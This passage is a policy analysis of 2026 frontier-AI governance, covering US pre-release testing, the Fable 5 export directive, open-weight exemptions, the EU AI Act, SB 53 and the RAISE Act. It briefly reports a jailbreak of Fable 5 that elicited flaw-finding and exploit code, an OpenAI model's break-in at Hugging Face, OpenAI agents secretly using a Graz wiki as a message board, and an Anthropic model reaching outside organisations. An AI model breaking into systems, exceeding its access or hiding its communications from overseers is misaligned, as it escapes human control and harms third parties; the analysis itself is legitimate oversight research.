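The Trump administration called the broad request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of large technology companies were just as suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks without it.

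Most of the experts consulted in November by the Chamber, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption. Several preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. One expert wanted prompt answers to such requests, and warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another favoured government regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

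The companies may already have more freedom than their request implies. The lawyer Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation could operate under current law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

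Protection for sharing security information is easy to justify because customers lose almost nothing from it. They would give up much more under an exemption for joint delays, and the benefit would depend on how quickly outsiders catch up. By Commey's formula, extending a delay from six months to twelve raises defenders' chance of finishing first by 13 percentage points against the slower adversaries in the earlier example, but by only 5 points against the faster ones. Even if an exemption let American companies agree to wait, a Chinese developer about to publish its weights could still do so on schedule.

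### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to a shared restriction in December 2026. In a joint statement that both published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public.

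The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those on sale, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are the closest the statement comes to a joint limit on a product, but they restrict one harmful use and do not delay any model's release.

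Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, whereas the December weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on.

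The government was more involved than the joint statement disclosed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement announced no pause, and in it the companies endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

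Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the Forum in their statement, although cryptographic attacks seem to fit its category of dangerous capabilities. The government could ask each company separately to hold back, which requires no agreement between competitors and so carries less antitrust risk. This approach also hides the decisions from the public. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this oversight secret were not entirely clear.

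Google did not sign the statement, and the statement binds no other developer. It acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs". A foreign team could find the same weaknesses, and can learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. Lasting protection therefore depends on replacing the vulnerable cryptography with post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Every other organisation that uses the older methods has to make the same change, and even then an attacker who has already copied its encrypted messages may be able to read them later.

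## Testing before release under the 2026 US executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers can choose whether to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

The US government was already testing unreleased models. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that companies agree to share and cannot block a release. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to CNN's Gold. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

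### How the order works

A developer that takes part goes through four steps:

1. The government runs a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good AI models are at hacking. Officials set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer asks whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
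3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and the model itself.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners receive the model. A developer that planned to give a model to 50 security firms on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The developer could sell the model to the public on 2 October or wait a year, because the order sets no minimum length for the partners' stage. The order adds a step at the start of a staged deployment but lets the developer decide how long defenders' head start lasts.

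The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking skills would not become a covered frontier model. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass them, but it also means that a developer outside the process cannot tell whether its model has crossed the threshold, so it could not follow the rule even if it wanted to.

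The order gives the NSA the main role and does not mention CAISI. A week after Trump signed it, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported a directive that weakened CAISI further.

A shortage of people to repair software slowed Project Glasswing, and other parts of the order address that shortage. Within 30 days, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they found and decide which patches were most urgent. The Department of Homeland Security had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

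The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause does not remove officials' powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had been due to sign a version of the order in May, with almost the same text but a review of up to 90 days, and cancelled at the last minute. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft, quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Other reports said he cancelled because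 the heads of the largest AI companies could not attend the ceremony. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign.

The White House gave no official reason for cutting the review from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so 30 looks like a compromise. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, approved of the change because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

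A long review can also use up defenders' head start. Suppose that other developers are already building a similar model, and that their work continues while the government examines the first one. In Commey's model, defenders then succeed only if adversaries find no substitute during a review of $r$ years and defenders win the race that follows, so the earlier chance $P$ becomes

$$P_r = e^{-sr}P.$$

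If adversaries need 5.5 months on average and defenders have a one-year window, $P$ is 0.53. A 30-day review lowers it to 0.44, and a 90-day review lowers it to 0.31. These figures are pessimistic, since adversaries cannot distil a model or buy access to it until someone outside the company can use it. They also leave out the review's possible benefits, such as exposing weak safeguards or giving the government time to repair its own systems. Still, a review helps most if it is short or if the chosen defenders can start work during it.

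### The government withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It required the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even when it happens inside the country.

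Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, describes this as the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The government's letter gave Anthropic no details. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

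Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the method to consist mainly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based in law.

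Anthropic then tested the claim about other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration.

These results are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They do not rule out that the same method could have unlocked something more dangerous, and a jailbreak matters more on a stronger model because the safeguards hold back more capability. The government has not published its own analysis, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account. CAISI, a government body, tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

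The directive was also badly matched to the danger. It would have let a criminal in Ohio with a jailbreak keep using Fable 5 while barring a hospital in Canada from using it at all. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it could not tell which users the directive allowed and which it barred.

On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

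In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The dispute also led to a small attempt at coordination. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first measure repeats Anthropic's defence in the dispute, and the Amazon method would score low on it. Even so, a scale agreed in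 advance would give a government better grounds for withdrawing a model than one company's report about another's product.

### The other releases under review

OpenAI was the next developer to hold back a model. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

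| Model | What the government did | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Issued an export control directive three days after launch | Unavailable to everyone for 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Issued the same directive | Unavailable for 14 days, then restored to selected US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI for a limited preview | Public launch 13 days after the preview |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before release | No known delay |

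The entry for Google's model comes from *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). All of these events happened before the government had finished designing the order's procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to direct requests and commands, so the table is a poor guide to how long an ordinary review takes.

### The framework that companies saw in August

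The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. The next day, officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

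Outsiders' information comes from people who attended or were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses the models.

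Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have to limit their use of the model while officials examined it. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which many earlier proposals for regulation ignored. A model can do harm before it is released, as an OpenAI model did when it helped break into Hugging Face.

A company could attend the meeting without having a model to submit. The framework would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not cover Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Nvidia attended, although its best-known models are open-weight and exempt.

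Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework would keep changing. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is sensible because publishing the procedure would let new developers know whom to contact and how long a decision takes without revealing any test questions. By September, groups on both left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework, and Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

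### Voluntary in law, risky to refuse

Critics with very different politics have called the scheme licensing in effect. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the directive against Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Joe Biden.

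Under the order, a company can ignore the framework without penalty. But the government can still use export controls against a model on sale, and it did so within ten days of ruling out mandatory licensing. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If the report is right, the government asked the company to act voluntarily before compelling it. Executives told Ramkumar's newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

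A company that considered only lost days could rationally refuse a review. Suppose the review delays a launch by 13 days, as the limited preview of GPT-5.6 did, and skipping it risks a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's. The company would then expect to lose fewer days by skipping the review if the chance of suspension were below $13/19$, or about 68 per cent. If the delay were the full 30 days, it would lose fewer days by skipping even if suspension were certain.

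A suspension is worse than a delay of the same length. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, with no idea when it could return. It was also preparing to sell shares, and investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its main product. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company in that position has good reason to accept a short review even if it doubts the legal basis.

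No company is known to have refused a review under the finished framework, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. Anthropic is not a clear example of refusal either, because it let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It lost access to the market anyway, so taking part does not guarantee a developer market access. A normal licence comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The developers most likely to be covered bear most of the burdens of licensing without those protections.

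VandeHei's report that the administration rejected or pulled back some models also supports the claim that testing before release is licensing in practice. That claim is therefore mostly right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but much weaker for a company whose models officials have never asked to see.

Pressure of this kind has an advantage over the Seoul commitments for staged deployment because, when officials ask the leading companies to wait, none of them has to trust the others to do the same. But the Center for American Progress is right that a secret process could favour one developer over another. It gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model but lets through one from a rival in which his family has invested. A developer that suspected such favouritism would have less reason to cooperate, and outsiders could not check whether the suspicion was justified.

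### The exemption for open-weight models

The order contains no exemption for open-weight models, because its definition of a covered model depends only on the hacking benchmark. Officials added the exemption when they designed the framework. According to Axios, the framework also states explicitly that it does not restrict open-weight models once developers have released them.

Part of the case for exempting open models was that they did not yet match the best American closed ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. A lighter burden could help smaller American companies catch up and give customers an alternative to both a few closed suppliers and Chinese open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.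 Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

The argument for adjustment clauses applies here too. If a Chinese developer has already published an equally capable model, delaying an American one may only send users to the Chinese model.

The first argument against the framework is that it omits models released for download, for which early testing is most valuable. The government was able to shut down Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic hosted it. If Nvidia had published the same model for download, a review before release would have been the only chance to prevent harm.

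The argument from capability does not really support an exemption either. An open-weight model that is too weak to worry about would score below the threshold anyway, so the exemption changes the result only for open-weight models that score above it, which should concern the government most. The exemption does spare small developers from having to find out where a secret threshold lies, but the government could solve that problem by testing their models quickly and telling them the result.

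Some open-weight developers doubt that the exemption helps them. Nolan reported that they worried customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. They also did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A better rule would let any developer request a test and would call for a delay only if the model crossed the threshold and no equally capable model was already public.

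Foreign developers are also outside the scheme, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington, and Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models to the NSA. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Officials were considering separate restrictions on the use of Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the treatment of open models could help Chinese developers.

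The Fable 5 case shows that the result can be uneven. For 19 days, Anthropic's customers could not use the model because the government had restricted it over its ability to find certain flaws. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, but the directive did not apply to it. Fable 5 was much more capable overall, so most of its dangerous capabilities remained scarce. A foreign open-weight model of the same strength would have made those capabilities widely available, and the directive would not have applied to it either.

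The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. American open models would then be tested like closed ones, at least when their developers feel unable to refuse, but anyone in the United States could still download an untested model from abroad.

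## Open-weight models under the EU AI Act and state law in California and New York

The US testing framework leaves out open-weight models, but the European Union's AI Act covers the most powerful ones. The Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) in the EU, wherever the developer is based. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models that do not exempt open weights. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these laws apply whether or not a developer has agreed to them. But they require little delay before a release and are hard to enforce against a company that does no business in the EU or the two states.

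### Which models the EU treats as a systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model can enter this class by having "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

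The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers should know whether they will cross it before they finish training, because they have to plan their computing in advance. The AI Office could therefore learn of a dangerous model some time before its release.

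Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for doing so.

The power to add models is important because some developers need much less computing than others. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

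$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about a third of the EU threshold, although R1 was close to the best closed models of early 2025. *DeepSeek*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that the treatment of models like R1 would be one of the AI Office's first important decisions. R1's own case was not urgent, because models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, 2025).

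### What open-source models are excused from

A developer whose model poses systemic risk has four extra duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. If the model were good at hacking, the developer would have testers try to make it write exploits, then add safeguards against the methods that worked. The developer would also have to protect the weights from theft and tell the AI Office if the model broke into another company's network.

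The other duties apply to general-purpose models of every size. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The article exempts open-source models from the first two duties. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that open-source developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative inside it.

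All three exemptions disappear if the model poses systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
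| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

According to recital 104, one of the recitals that explain the Act's articles, legislators excused open models from transparency duties because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text). That reasoning does not extend to systemic risk, because inspecting the weights of a model that helps people make weapons does not stop anyone from using it.

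To count as open source, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Some well-known open-weight models may not qualify. The licence for Kimi K3, for instance, requires companies to make a deal with Moonshot before they sell the model as a service, according to the newsletter Interconnected. A model with systemic risk, though, would get no exemption whatever its licence.

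### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a company may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

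The chapter's security rules contain something close to an adjustment clause. A company must protect a model's weights until it publishes or deletes them, unless a more capable model is already available for download. This exception is narrower than Google's or OpenAI's clause because a rival's careless hosted release does not trigger it, and because it relaxes only the protection of weights. The developer must still evaluate the model and guard against misuse.

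An April 2026 list of signatories to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 28 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral missed its Seoul deadline, but the Code gives the AI Office a way to hold it to a similar promise.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). None of the large Chinese developers was on the April list of signatories. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and Moonshot and Z.ai are also absent from the April list.

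Companies that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the Act. They have to show the European Commission that they comply in some other adequate way, whereas for signatories the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. Refusing therefore makes compliance somewhat less convenient and predictable for a company, and harder for outsiders to judge. Meta at least publishes a safety framework, but there is little public evidence on whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai meets the EU's safety duties.

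### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties took effect in August 2025 and the AI Office's enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers article by article:

- Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model and test it, or have someone else do so.
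- Under Article 93, it can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the main rules.

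The European Commission normally holds a formal dialogue before issuing an Article 93 order, and it can make promises from that dialogue binding. It says it prefers informal talks with developers and will use its new powers when talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their weights, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request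 receives a second one, and only then risks a fine.

The August requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that these requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

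It is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts testing before release, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The uncertainty also affects open-weight models, because their developer controls the weights only before release.

The duty to report incidents has already led to one report, in a different case. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported it. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement.

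On 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. No recall order is known to have followed. There is also no publicly known enforcement action against a Chinese developer or over an open-weight model, although some of the unnamed companies that received copyright questions could be Chinese.

Enforcement started slowly partly because the team is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, and by October the AI safety unit had about 40. Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In the first four months, the AI Office asked questions but issued no known orders. Four months is also the low end of AISI's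 estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking, so a head start could run out while the AI Office is still collecting documents.

### An order that arrives after the download

The AI Office could stop European customers from using a hosted model by ordering its developer to block them. If the developer had published the weights, it could comply by removing its download page, closing its own hosted version and withholding updates, but copies already downloaded would stay in use.

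An order to reduce a risk has the same weakness. Suppose researchers find a way to make an open-weight model write working exploits, and the AI Office tells the developer to fix it. The developer can publish a repaired version, but an attacker will keep the old one. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

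A licence that forbids dangerous uses does little to prevent them either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Evaluation before release is therefore the most useful of the EU's duties for open weights, provided that the developer tests the model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker could. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge for biological work. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI published the weights even though it concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

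The Act would not necessarily have prevented that release. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they don't need the AI Office's permission to publish. To stop a mistaken release, the AI Office would have to spot the mistake from the notification and documents it receives, and act before the developer published the weights.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

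These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the company's internal governance and the security of its unreleased weights. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of the model's risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

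Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its published framework. A company that had promised in its framework to withhold a certain kind of model could be fined for releasing it. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Frontier Model Forum's agreement made such fines possible.

However, the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. If a company's framework contains an adjustment clause, the company can also relax its safeguards after a rival's release without violating the framework.

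SB 53 does not require outside testing. A developer must describe the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it may report that it used none. The law also gives California no power to block or delay a release. Brookings describes this approach as choosing transparency and disclosure over restrictions on capabilities.

California's SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a covered model's weights triggers the same reports as selling access to it. The law's security rules apply to the weights only until the developer releases them.

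### How SB 53 has worked so far

Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that it would be hard to enforce. The group said the state had no systematic way to check whether companies complied, and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

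Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They think the law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own protections and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can then check the claims. They consider the law a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

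Their account also suggests that the checking has barely begun. A year after the law passed, they still consider basic questions open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They largely concede ARI's point about verification, although they and ARI disagree about whether the law is a good foundation.

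The report's contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject. Some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. These ties may also make them more sympathetic to a law that relies on companies' expertise. Outsiders have little data to test their judgement, and California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027.

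SB 53 helps staged deployment mainly by letting rivals read what each large company has promised and giving them some assurance that breaking the promise would be costly. That could make a developer more willing to wait. A larger penalty would be more reassuring, since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. These developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up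 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have done much more for staged deployment. It prohibited developers from releasing any model, including an open-weight one, that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed changes removed that ban. The law still requires disclosure, but it does not require outside testing or provide any power to stop a release.

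| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | $10^{25}$ operations, or designation | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
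| Outside testing | AI Office can demand access | Not required | Not required |
| Power over a release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A release from outside the United States and the EU

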